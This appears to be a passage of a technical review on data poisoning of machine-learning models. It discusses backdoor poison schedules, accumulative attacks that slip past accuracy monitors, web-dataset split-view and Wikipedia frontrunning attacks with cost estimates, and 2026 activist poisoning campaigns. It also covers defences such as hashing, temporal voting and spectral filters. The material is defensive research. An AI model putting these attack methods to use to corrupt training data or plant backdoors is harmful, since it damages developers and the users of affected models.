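The uniform runs used more poison but acquired the backdoor earlier in training. Their 200th poisoned block arrived 0.2% of the way through the run, after about 26 batches, when the learning rate was still at about 17% of its peak and the model had learned very little. The ramp's 200th block arrived 13% of the way through. The uniform runs received about 1,200 poisoned blocks during the warm-up alone, and many of their early blocks may have been wasted because the model could not yet learn from them.

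Every uniform run already had the backdoor by 13% of training, so these runs can't show how few samples a more mature model would have needed. The model had trained on the 5,000 blocks by the time the backdoor appeared, but far fewer may have been enough.

Maturity can't be the only cause. The uniform ProGen2 models showed the backdoor at 4.3% of training, but a ramped model at the same stage had received only about 21 poisoned blocks and showed no sign of it. A model apparently needs both some general training and a certain amount of poison to learn the backdoor.

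Koilakos and colleagues attribute the ramp's advantage partly to maturity and partly to recency. Recency is the weaker explanation, because the uniform models' poison was more recent and there was much more of it. Half of the ramp's first 200 blocks arrived in the last 460 million tokens before the checkpoint, compared with the last 260 million for half of the uniform schedule's first 5,001.

The tenfold difference in total budget can't directly explain the result either, because poison that hasn't arrived yet has no effect on a checkpoint. The budget matters only through its effect on the poisoning rate, which was 0.026% of incoming blocks at the ramp's 200th block, compared with 1% in the uniform runs.

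That difference in rate raises the issue of crowding again. The medians of the two schedules differ by a factor of 12 to 14 when measured in poisoned blocks, but by a factor of only 1.6 for ProGen2 and 1.9 for ProtGPT2 when measured in batches that contain poison. If eight poisoned blocks in a batch teach the model little more than one does, most of the ramp's advantage disappears.

This explanation is only a possibility. Souly and colleagues saw crowding have an effect at densities of 10% and more, whereas the uniform protein batches were 1% poison. When they varied the overall poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, the number of poisoned samples predicted success well. For the explanation to hold, crowding would have to matter at much lower densities in the protein models, perhaps because those models were much less mature. Ramps needed less poison in these runs, but the runs don't show that rising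 exposure itself makes poison more effective.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An obvious next step is a uniform run with the ramp's budget of 11,723 poisoned blocks. With one poisoned block in every thousand, no batch would contain more than one. But if the backdoor appeared after 400 poisoned blocks, at 3.4% of training, it would still be unclear whether the cause was the lower density or the extra training the model had received by then.

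A better experiment would train two branches from each of three clean checkpoints, taken after 1%, 13% and 50% of training. Every branch would run for 1,000 batches at the same fixed learning rate. In one branch from each checkpoint, every batch would contain one poisoned block. In the other, every eighth batch would contain eight poisoned blocks and the rest would be clean. Both branches would receive the same 1,000 poisoned blocks over the same stretch of training, so they would differ only in how many updates included poison.

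If the crowded branch needed more blocks, the number of separate updates would explain at least part of the ramp's advantage. The model's maturity would also explain part of it if branches started 1% of the way through training needed more blocks than those started at 13%. Continuing every branch on the same clean data would then show which backdoors last.

Each of the six branches would take about 6.6% of the computation of a full protein run, so together they would take about 40%. The experiment would need several random seeds, because every run in the study used the same one. A small language model and a harmless target phrase would be enough to test the explanation, so the experiment doesn't need biological data.

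## Spreading a budget over models that keep learning

In every run so far, the experimenter fixed the schedule before training began, and training ended with a finished model to test. Many deployed systems keep training indefinitely. A recommendation service, for example, may update its model every hour on what users have just clicked and put the new version straight into use. The final cumulative rate *c*(1) then has no meaning, because there is no final sample. An attacker who can see how the model is responding can also decide what to add next, and save the budget for when it will do the most harm.

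### A long preparation and one bad batch

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied availability attacks on models that train on live data. They assume that a monitor stops training if the model's accuracy drops noticeably. An attacker who does as much damage as possible with every batch causes a gradual decline, which gives the monitor time to step in. In the accumulative attack, the attacker first makes the model fragile over a long phase while keeping its accuracy almost level, then uses a single batch to do the damage in one update.

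To see how this is possible, let β be the learning rate, *g* the gradient of the loss on the next batch, and *v* the gradient of the loss on separate validation data. The update moves the parameters by −β*g*, so the validation loss changes by approximately

−β v·g.

In ordinary training, the gradients *v* and *g* point in similar directions, so *v*·*g* is positive and the loss falls. An attacker who controls only the next batch can change only *g*. The accumulative attack first moves the model, which changes both gradients. If both have length 1 and point in the same direction, an update with β = 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.1. If both have length 5 and point in opposite directions, an update with the same β raises the loss by about 2.5.

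The attacker tries to make *v*·*g* as negative as possible without letting the preparation itself raise the validation loss by more than a tolerance γ. Each preparatory batch is therefore designed both to push the model roughly where a clean batch would have pushed it, which protects accuracy, and to make the last batch more harmful. A constant λ sets the balance between these aims. Pang and colleagues call the last batch the "trigger batch", a term unrelated to the trigger of a backdoor. The attacker needs the model's current parameters at every step, which few outsiders would have.

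The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and began with 40 clean passes over the data, after which accuracy was 83.38%. The best-known result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model and send them to a server. Accuracy was still 82.09% after 1,000 preparatory updates, but one more update, computed from a clean batch, cut it to 27.66%. A single poisoned batch without preparation cut accuracy only to 72.07%. The damage grew with the number of preparatory updates. With a clean last batch, accuracy ended at 84.12% after 50 preparatory updates, 63.02% after 200 and 41.71% after 500.

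In that simulation, however, the attacker altered the updates that devices sent, which gives much more direct control than altering training data. The drops were far smaller in the online-learning experiments, where the attacker could only make small changes to images. The table lists these drops in percentage points, by the share of each batch altered.

| Share of each batch altered | Drop with a fixed last batch | Drop with a last batch optimised during the preparation |
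|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.67 | 12.03 |
| 80% | 5.37 | 12.09 |
| 60% | 4.02 | 12.40 |
| 50% | 3.11 | 8.25 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 5.49 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 6.23 |

Without preparation, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 1.27 to 2.86 points, depending on how much the attacker could change each pixel. So at shares of 10% and 20%, preparation added little or nothing unless the attacker also kept improving the last batch. Preparation also risked exposing the attack. In seven of the 20 settings that Pang and colleagues tried, accuracy had already fallen by more than three points before the last batch arrived, so a fairly strict monitor would have stopped those runs in time.

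The two poisoning rates also differ widely in this attack. Two passes of fully altered data after 40 clean passes give an instantaneous rate of 100% but a cumulative rate of 2/42, or 4.76%.

A cap on the size of each update weakens the attack. In the federated simulation, accuracy after the last batch was 27.66% under a loose cap, 69.54% under a cap ten times tighter, and 80.98% under one a hundred times tighter. Tight caps also slow ordinary learning. Pang and colleagues report that the accumulative samples were harder for anomaly detectors to spot than those of a greedy attack.

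### How many tasks, how much in each, and in which direction

The accumulative attack assumes a defender who only monitors accuracy, which is a rather weak defence. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask what any defence of a certain type could achieve. A continual learner trains on tasks one after another, usually without keeping the earlier data. In their theory, the learner fits each new task subject to a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters. A heavier penalty preserves more old knowledge but slows adaptation.

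The attacker knows the current model and data, and chooses how many of the *T* tasks to poison (*K*), how much to alter each one, and whether to shift the mean of the data or raise its variance. The budget per task, *M*, caps the expected squared size of the alteration, so it limits the strength of the poison rather than the number of samples.

The third choice turns out to matter a great deal, and the one-dimensional case in Hu and Duan's proof shows why. Suppose the learner is estimating a single number, and each task supplies one noisy measurement of it. The learner keeps a fraction *c*ₜ of its old estimate and takes the rest from the new measurement. Its error *e*ₜ then follows

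eₜ = cₜeₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)(εₜ + ηₜ),

where εₜ is ordinary noise and ηₜ is the attacker's alteration. One such learner simply averages all the measurements, so each has a weight of 1/*T* in the end. If the attacker adds 2 to every measurement, the average is off by 2, and the squared error is 4 no matter how many tasks there are. The attacker could spend the same budget, *M* = 4, on random alterations with a mean of zero. These mostly cancel out and add only 4/*T* to the expected squared error, which is 0.04 after 100 tasks.

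No other penalty would protect the learner from the constant shift. If the effect of its starting point eventually disappears, the learner ends up off by the full shift. Otherwise, it isn't guaranteed to converge even without an attack. Random alterations prevent convergence only if *M* grows at least in proportion to *T*.

Hu and Duan's results cover four cases. In the table, "frequent" means the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the tasks, and "infrequent" means the attacker poisons a fixed number of them, no matter how long the series is. A budget is "unbounded" if it grows at least in proportion to *T*.

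| Attacks | Budget per task | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Mean | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Mean or variance | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Mean or variance | Converges with the first defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Variance only | Converges, with lower error under the second defence |

"No guarantee" means that on some learning problems every penalty-based method can fail, not that every attack of this kind succeeds.

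The first defence compares the learner's two most recent updates, after removing the influence of the model they started from so that older attacks can't distort the comparison. If the resulting score rises far above its recent average, the system discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which task was poisoned. This check catches large alterations, and any small enough to pass do limited harm. The guaranteed error is proportional to *K*²/*T*, so doubling the number of attacks quadruples the number of tasks needed for the same guarantee. The proof covers linear regression in which every task has the same correct answer and the attacker changes only labels.

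Hu and Duan tested this defence on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They split each dataset into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten tasks at random. The defence detected every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 it also kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked model, but that test was probably easy because the attacker added a constant 10 to every input feature. Subtler shifts would have shown more about the defence's limits. Even this attack left no clear sign in the CIFAR-100 accuracy curve, so the kind of monitor Pang and colleagues assume could have missed it.

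The second defence is for attackers who add bounded noise to many tasks. These attackers do the most damage by putting all the noise where the model is most sensitive, so the defence adjusts the penalty until the most exposed directions are equally sensitive. This makes the error smaller, but in the special case that Hu and Duan solve, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* with or without the defence, where *T* is the number of tasks.

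Hu and Duan also tested a learner that stores a few clean examples from earlier tasks and trains on them again alongside each new task. It resisted the ten shifted tasks better than an undefended penalty-based learner because the clean examples counteracted the poisoning. It did worse when the attacker added noise to every task.

### Dividing a budget between unequal samples

Hu and Duan give every poisoned task the same budget. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) ask how an attacker should divide a single budget between samples of unequal importance. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, but the answer also applies to data that arrives over time.

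Their measure of a sample's importance is its temporal-difference error, δ. This is the gap between the value the agent predicted for an action and the reward it received plus the value it predicts for what comes next. If the attacker alters sample *i* by an amount *a*ᵢ, the problem is to maximise

Σ |δᵢ|aᵢ, subject to Σ aᵢ² ≤ C,

where *C* is the total budget. The solution makes each alteration proportional to |δᵢ|. Suppose two samples have errors of 3 and 1, and *C* is 10. Alterations of 3 and 1 give a total effect of 10. An equal split gives 8.9, and spending everything on the first sample gives 9.5. The best division is uneven but not completely concentrated, because squaring makes large alterations expensive.

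In Qiu and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot, an agent trained with one standard algorithm scored 3,718 on clean data. At one setting, harmful alterations to randomly chosen samples reduced the score to 2,129, fixed-size alterations to samples with high errors reduced it to 929, and the proportional division reduced it to 681. Choosing the right samples therefore lowered the score much more than adjusting the size of each alteration.

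The proportional division did more damage than the fixed size in 27 of 28 comparisons, although the paper claims it did so in all 28. For one of the four algorithms, at three of its seven settings, fixed-size alterations to high-error samples did less damage than alterations to random ones. The temporal-difference error is evidently an imperfect guide to a sample's influence. The paper doesn't explain how it matched the total budgets of the two strategies, and it presents no tests of its claim that the alterations evade detection.

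### When to concentrate and when to spread

The same mathematics shows how an attacker can best divide a budget over time. In the one-number example above, the final error from the attack is the sum of the alterations, each multiplied by the weight its measurement has at the end. If the sum of the squared alterations is capped, the best alteration to each measurement is proportional to that weight. A learner that averages everything gives all measurements equal weight, so the attacker should spread the budget evenly. If the learner always keeps 90% of its old estimate, a measurement loses a tenth of its remaining weight with every later task, so the attacker should save most of the budget for the end.

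The table shows how far off the estimate is after 100 tasks if the squares of the alterations add up to 100.

| How the attacker spends the budget | Learner that averages everything | Learner that keeps 90% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100 tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evenly over the last ten tasks | 0.32 | 2.06 |
| All on the last task | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| All on the first task | 0.10 | 0.00003 |
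| In proportion to final weight | 1.00 | 2.29 |

An early attack on the second learner has little lasting effect, with only a tenth of it remaining after 22 more tasks. But the learner forgets good data just as fast, which makes its estimate less precise even when nobody attacks. The variance of the estimate never falls below about 5% of the variance of a single measurement, while the average of 100 measurements gets down to 1%. Forgetting also gives no protection against repeated attacks.

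The best way to spread the budget also depends on how it is measured. If the cap is on the plain sum of the alterations, large alterations use no more of the budget per unit than small ones, so the attacker should spend it all on the task with the highest weight. If the attacker can poison only a certain number of tasks, with a cap on each, the best plan is to use the full cap on the tasks with the highest weights.

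All of this assumes that an alteration has the same effect whatever came before it. The accumulative attack works because that isn't true of neural networks. It spreads the poison over many updates, and the early batches change how much harm the last one does, so most of the damage occurs in a single update.

### Models that adapt to their users' inputs

Test-time adaptation lets a deployed model adjust to the inputs it receives, for example when a camera starts producing blurred pictures. The inputs have no labels, so the model learns from its own predictions. An attacker can poison the model by sending it inputs that make its answers worse for other users.

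Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier work exaggerated this danger by letting the attacker read the model's current parameters or other users' inputs, or poison the model before adaptation started. Their attacker knows only the original model and the answers to its own queries. However, it still poisons half of all inputs and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the smallest limit that Pang and colleagues used.

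Su and colleagues designed two attacks. One uses inputs that leave the model as uncertain as possible between wrong answers, and the other uses inputs that make it confidently wrong. The table shows the percentage of ordinary users' images that the model misclassified under seven adaptation methods on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Without adaptation, it misclassified 43.81%.

| Method | No attack | Uncertain inputs | Confidently wrong inputs |
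|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 73.86 | 54.07 |
| RPL | 21.00 | 72.40 | 51.99 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 29.73 | 45.20 |
| TTAC | 17.41 | 18.67 | 34.00 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 24.56 | 26.80 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 17.00 | 19.06 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.54 | 18.12 |

Under attack, TENT and RPL did worse than a model that never adapted, while ROID and CoTTA were barely affected. The main reason is how much each method lets a new input change the model. TENT and RPL learn from every input, and uncertain inputs produce large updates, so the poison has a lot of influence. EATA skips inputs on which the model is too uncertain, which blocks much of the first attack but not the second, which relies on confident errors.

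Su and colleagues tested this explanation by adding safeguards one at a time to a simple method like TENT. Ignoring uncertain inputs cut the error from 73.86% to 35.86% under the first attack, but only from 54.07% to 46.24% under the second. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image then lowered the errors to 20.05% and 24.01%. Adding a slowly moving average of the model's parameters lowered them to 19.76% and 20.22%, about the error without an attack. In their setup, the average moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model at each update, so ten bad updates in a row can move it at most about 1% of the way.

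Another safeguard, deliberate forgetting, gives each parameter a 1% chance of being reset to its original value at every update, so about half of the parameters are reset at least once within 69 updates. On its own, it reduced the error to 50.68% under the first attack and 29.68% under the second, but it added nothing once the other safeguards were in place.

The experiments also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model's current state. For three of the methods, the confident attack caused an average error of 27.74% when the attacker had access only to the original model, and 45.48% when the attacker had access to the current one. An attacker who used the model's answers to keep an approximate copy up to date reached 42.02%. Hiding the parameters therefore gave little protection if the attacker could see the model's answers.

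Su and colleagues compared poison spread evenly through the stream with the same amount concentrated in a short period. They conclude that concentration generally works better, but the evidence is thin. On the corrupted CIFAR-10, concentration raised the average error from 35.61% to 36.42% for the confident attack and from 36.25% to 36.78% for the uncertain one. On the corrupted CIFAR-100, it lowered the error for the confident attack by about a percentage point. The results also differed between methods. EATA was more vulnerable to concentrated confident errors, and RPL was less so. Because the error is averaged over all the ordinary inputs, a short collapse followed by recovery can produce the same average as a slight but lasting decline.

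## When poisoned data enters a dataset: snapshots, earliness and duration

An attacker publishes a poisoned sample on one day, a developer collects it on another, and the model trains on it later still. In systems that learn from live data, these dates largely determine where the sample falls in the training run. They no longer do if a developer shuffles the data before training.

Suppose a corpus holds 36 equal months of web pages, and an attacker posts 720 poisoned pages in the last month. If the developer shuffles the corpus, about 20 of those pages fall in each thirty-sixth of the run, which is close to a uniform schedule. If the developer trains in date order, all 720 fall in the final 2.8% of the run, where the instantaneous rate is 36 times the final cumulative rate. The attacker has produced a burst by choosing when to post. The burst may have little effect, since the learning rate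 is often close to zero by the end of a run.

Shuffling hides the dates from the model, but the developer can keep them and use them for defence. Dates also determine whether poison gets into a dataset.

### What sixty dollars could buy

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from distributing the images. Users download the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and a new owner can change what those addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different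 content at the same address.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that, at 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In COYO-700M, that is about 75,000 images. The buyer could not have changed the captions, which are stored in the dataset's list alongside the image URLs.

To test whether changing only the images was enough, the group replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases, and made a safety filter label a harmless image as unsafe in more than 90%. The 1,000 images had suitable captions and were hosted on domains that would have cost up to $1,000 in total, so the $60 figure does not apply to this attack.

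The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets. The shares are minimums, and the last column gives each share multiplied by the size of its dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
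| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Carlini and colleagues emphasise that older datasets are easier to poison, since more of their domains have expired. This is true of the share of a dataset that an attacker can poison, but the same money buys over a thousand times as many images in COYO-700M as in FaceScrub. Big recent datasets therefore look more exposed to attacks whose success depends on the number of poisoned images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of it, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

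Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands, so two laboratories that both report training on LAION-400M may have trained on different pictures. To find out how many people still download these datasets, the group bought a few expired domains for each one, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

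### Edits that last a few minutes

An attacker can easily edit Wikipedia, but editors undo about half of all malicious edits within five minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots, complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot process reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the website a minute later. The process was regular enough for an outsider to predict when it would reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this predictability.

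Without making any edits themselves, they estimated from records of past edits and snapshots that well-timed edits could have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25.3% in one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. They don't expect anyone to poison that much of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents would have to poison a far smaller share.

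### Integrity checks and delayed snapshots

The defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file changes. The maintainer publishes the hash of each image as first collected, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the maintainer computed the hashes before the attacker took over and the software checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one used them.

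Strict checking also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images collected for CC-3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft an altered image that passes the check.

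Carlini and colleagues propose copying Wikipedia articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They calculate that if the copying is spread over 24 hours in random order, a malicious edit would miss the snapshot 89.5% of the time, unless the attacker keeps restoring it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits undone from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look correct to a human reader. A general web crawl also has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to correct it.

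Some maintainers responded by adding hashes of the image contents. By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets had them (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B), and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, had gained an option to verify them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

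### Earliness and duration

Budgets as cheap as these are the reason Wang and Feizi prefer to limit an attack by time. In their threat model, each sample carries a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. The attacker may insert and remove any number of samples. Two measures describe the attack. If *t*_end is when collection ends, and *t*_first and *t*_last are the birth dates of the earliest and latest samples that the attacker inserted or removed, then

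earliness = t_end − t_first + 1,

duration = t_last − t_first + 1.

If collection runs for 71 months and the attacker is active from month 60 through month 62, the earliness is 12 months and the duration is 3 months. Both values are the same whether the attacker posted ten pages or ten million, although the symmetric distance would differ greatly between those two attacks. Duration cannot exceed earliness, and the two are equal if the attacker is still active when collection ends.

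A limit on earliness suits a developer who thinks nobody was attacking before a certain date, while a limit on duration suits one who expects to notice and block an attacker after a while but can't say when the attack might begin. Both make an attack harder in a way that posting more pages can't get around, because an attacker can't backdate the start of the attack.

### Models from different months vote

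Wang and Feizi also built a simple defence, temporal aggregation, based on these limits. The developer divides the data into periods, such as months. At the end of each period, the developer trains one new classifier on the last *n* periods of data and keeps the older classifiers unchanged. The latest *k* classifiers each vote on an input's label, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed ordering of the labels settles ties. Many companies already retrain on recent data every month, so the defence adds little training.

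The guarantee comes from counting how many votes an attacker could have changed. An attack with an earliness of τ months can't have affected any classifier trained before it began, so it reaches at most the latest τ. An attack with a duration of τ months can come at any point, and each month of data feeds into *n* classifiers, so it reaches at most τ + *n* − 1 consecutive ones. Call the number of classifiers within reach *m*. The worst the attacker can do is turn all *m* votes to a single rival label. The result therefore can't change if

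votes for the winner out of reach ≥ votes for the rival out of reach + m,

with one extra vote needed if the rival would win a tie. The developer checks this for every rival and, when the limit is on duration, for every possible starting month.

For example, nine monthly classifiers, each trained on a single month (*n* = 1), might vote on whether a headline belongs under "politics" or "travel". If the seven oldest vote for politics and the two newest for travel, politics wins 7 to 2.

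| Limit on the attack | Worst case | Politics votes left | Most votes travel can get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliness of 4 months | The newest four classifiers | 5 | 4 | Politics is certain |
| Earliness of 5 months | The newest five classifiers | 4 | 5 | Travel could win |
| Duration of 2 months | Any two of the older classifiers in a row | 5 | 4 | Politics is certain |
| Duration of 3 months | Any three of the older classifiers in a row | 4 | 5 | Travel could win |

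The prediction is safe against any attack that began within the last four months or lasted no more than two. The earliness limit is longer here because the two newest classifiers already vote for travel, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. If each classifier had instead trained on two months of data and voted the same way, a two-month attack would reach three classifiers, lowering the duration limit to one month but leaving the earliness limit at four.

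The guarantee covers a prediction's stability, so a wrong prediction can have as strong a guarantee as a right one. It also applies to data that may already be poisoned. If the vote passes the test for a duration of two months, no past attack lasting two months or less can have changed the outcome.

### How well it worked on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017, in 41 categories. Each month, the system sorted the new headlines using only data from earlier months. The test covered the last 35 of the 71 months, which contained 91,329 headlines. Every classifier was a small trainable layer on top of RoBERTa, an existing language model.

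Without voting, a classifier trained on only the latest month was 54.09% accurate, compared with 53.15% for one trained on the latest 12 months. The news changes quickly enough that adding older data slightly reduced overall accuracy. Extending the training period from one month to twelve lowered accuracy from 59.00% to 25.56% in the "world news" category but raised it from 52.30% to 62.26% in "travel".

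With 24 voting classifiers, each trained on one month of data, accuracy barely dropped. For a sizable share of the headlines, the system was provably right despite any attack that started no more than 8 to 11 months before collection ended, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. No certificate can exceed 12 months with these settings, because an attacker who reaches 13 classifiers can win the vote even if all 24 would otherwise agree. If each of the 24 classifiers instead trains on 12 months of data, even a unanimous vote can't be certified against an attack longer than one month.

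These are calculations from the votes on clean data, and no one tested an actual attack. They cover poison in the headlines but not in RoBERTa's pretraining text, which all 24 classifiers share. Extending the method to a large language model would be hard because it would require training many models, each on a small slice of the data, running them all, and finding a way for them to vote on free text.

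### Can the dates be trusted?

The guarantee depends on attackers being unable to set a sample's birth date directly. They may still choose when to post, or block a clean sample and put it back later. But if they could give new poison old dates, they could reach every classifier at once, and the guarantee would offer no protection.

HuffPost's dates are fairly safe because the publisher assigns them. On the open web, a site's owner can print any date on a page. Split-view poisoning is a worse problem, because an address collected in 2015 can return a picture that someone put there last week. The list would then have the right date for the address but not for the picture. A developer could instead use the date its own crawler first downloaded each item, as Wang and Feizi suggest for continuous collection. The developer then has to trust only its own records, but it must have been collecting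 for years. If it downloads a whole archive in one month, every sample gets the same date and the samples can't be divided by date for a vote.

### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to help corrupt AI training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project supplies links for owners to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, which cites *The Register*, five people are involved, some of whom work for major AI companies.

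They promise a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data, but its effect depends on how much of it developers collect and keep. There appear to be no public figures for how many sites have joined or how much of the data has ended up in a training set.

Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to the October 2025 finding that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor. That finding supports the campaign less than its organisers think, because it concerned rare triggers. The harm from buggy code without a trigger should depend on its share of the training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, even a 0.1% share would require 10 billion tokens of bad code to get past the developer's filters.

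A Reddit community devoted to poisoning also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success came in June, when coordinated posts put a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, which has since been corrected. Search summaries normally draw on pages retrieved when someone asks a question. The false answer appeared too soon after the posts to be good evidence that anybody had trained a model on them, although AdNews describes the model as absorbing the posts. Reddit told AdNews it had not acted against the community because its posts are clearly satire.

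Other website owners use tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian article on how AI poisoning works, tarpits are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time and computing power. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, sells a version that large publishers use. Nobody can prove that such methods work on a broad scale, according to the article. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but this doesn't show that any model has been harmed.

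TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the big commercial models as hard targets because AI companies clean their data before training. The danger is greater, according to the article, for systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often train on narrower datasets with fewer checks. However, crawled web pages would first have to reach those datasets.

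An open campaign has no planned end, which also distinguishes it from the attacks that temporal aggregation handles best. If Poison Fountain's material has been reaching crawlers since January 2026, its earliness in a dataset collected through October is ten months. By the following January it would be 13 months, and even a unanimous vote of 24 monthly classifiers could no longer rule out its influence.

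## How anomaly filters score training data and why low rates are hard to detect

Anomaly filters examine the samples themselves, so unlike date-based defences, they do not need dates that the developer can trust. Different filters use different criteria for what is unusual, and a low poisoning rate hampers some of them much more than others.

Most filters for images score each image's features rather than its pixels. Features are the numbers that an inner layer of a neural network produces when it processes the image. Two photographs of the same bird may differ in every pixel and still have similar features. Below, *h* is the feature vector of one sample and μ is the average feature vector of its class.

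### Distance, density and shape

The simplest score is a sample's distance from the centre of its labelled class, ‖*h* − μ‖. It relies on the clean samples of a class forming one compact cloud, with the poisoned samples outside it. This suits crude dirty-label attacks, in which a lorry labelled "deer" may be far from the images of real deer. The score works badly for a class with several natural groups, because the centre may fall in the empty space between them.

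A density filter scores a sample by its distance to its *k*th nearest neighbour, so it doesn't assume that a class has a particular number of groups. But poisoned samples can be one another's neighbours, so the filter can get worse as the attacker adds more of them. Suppose *k* is 20 and the poisoned samples are nearly identical. If there are ten, the 20th nearest neighbour of each is a distant clean sample, and all ten stand out. If there are 250, the 20 nearest neighbours of each are also poisoned, and the samples appear to be in an unusually dense part of the data.

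Local intrinsic dimension measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around a point quadruples the number of neighbours inside it, while in a solid the number rises eightfold. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours, a standard estimate of the dimension is

m = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)].

The filter relies on the assumption that clean samples lie near a surface of fairly low dimension and that poisoned samples lie off it, where the estimate is unusually high. Poisoned samples that cluster can also distort this estimate.

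A Gaussian model also takes into account the shape of the cloud. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean features, which records how much they vary in each direction, the score is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

A deviation of 5 adds only 1 to the score in a direction where the clean variance is 25, but it adds 25 where the variance is 1. To estimate the clean mean and covariance, the developer needs either trusted data or a method that tolerates some poison.

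### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that needs no trusted data. It relies on the fact that a trigger is a strong clue to the attacker's label, so a network trained on the poisoned data tends to develop a feature that responds to it. All the poisoned samples share that feature. The filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the features of every sample.
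2. Within each class, centre the features by subtracting their mean.
3. Find the top singular vector *v*, which is the direction in which the centred features vary most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its projection on that direction, ((*h* − μ)·*v*)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

When Tran and colleagues added poisoned aeroplanes to the "bird" class of CIFAR-10, the poison created a new main direction in the network's learned representations. The largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. No similar method worked on the raw pixels, so the developer has to train a network on the poisoned data, remove the poison and train again.

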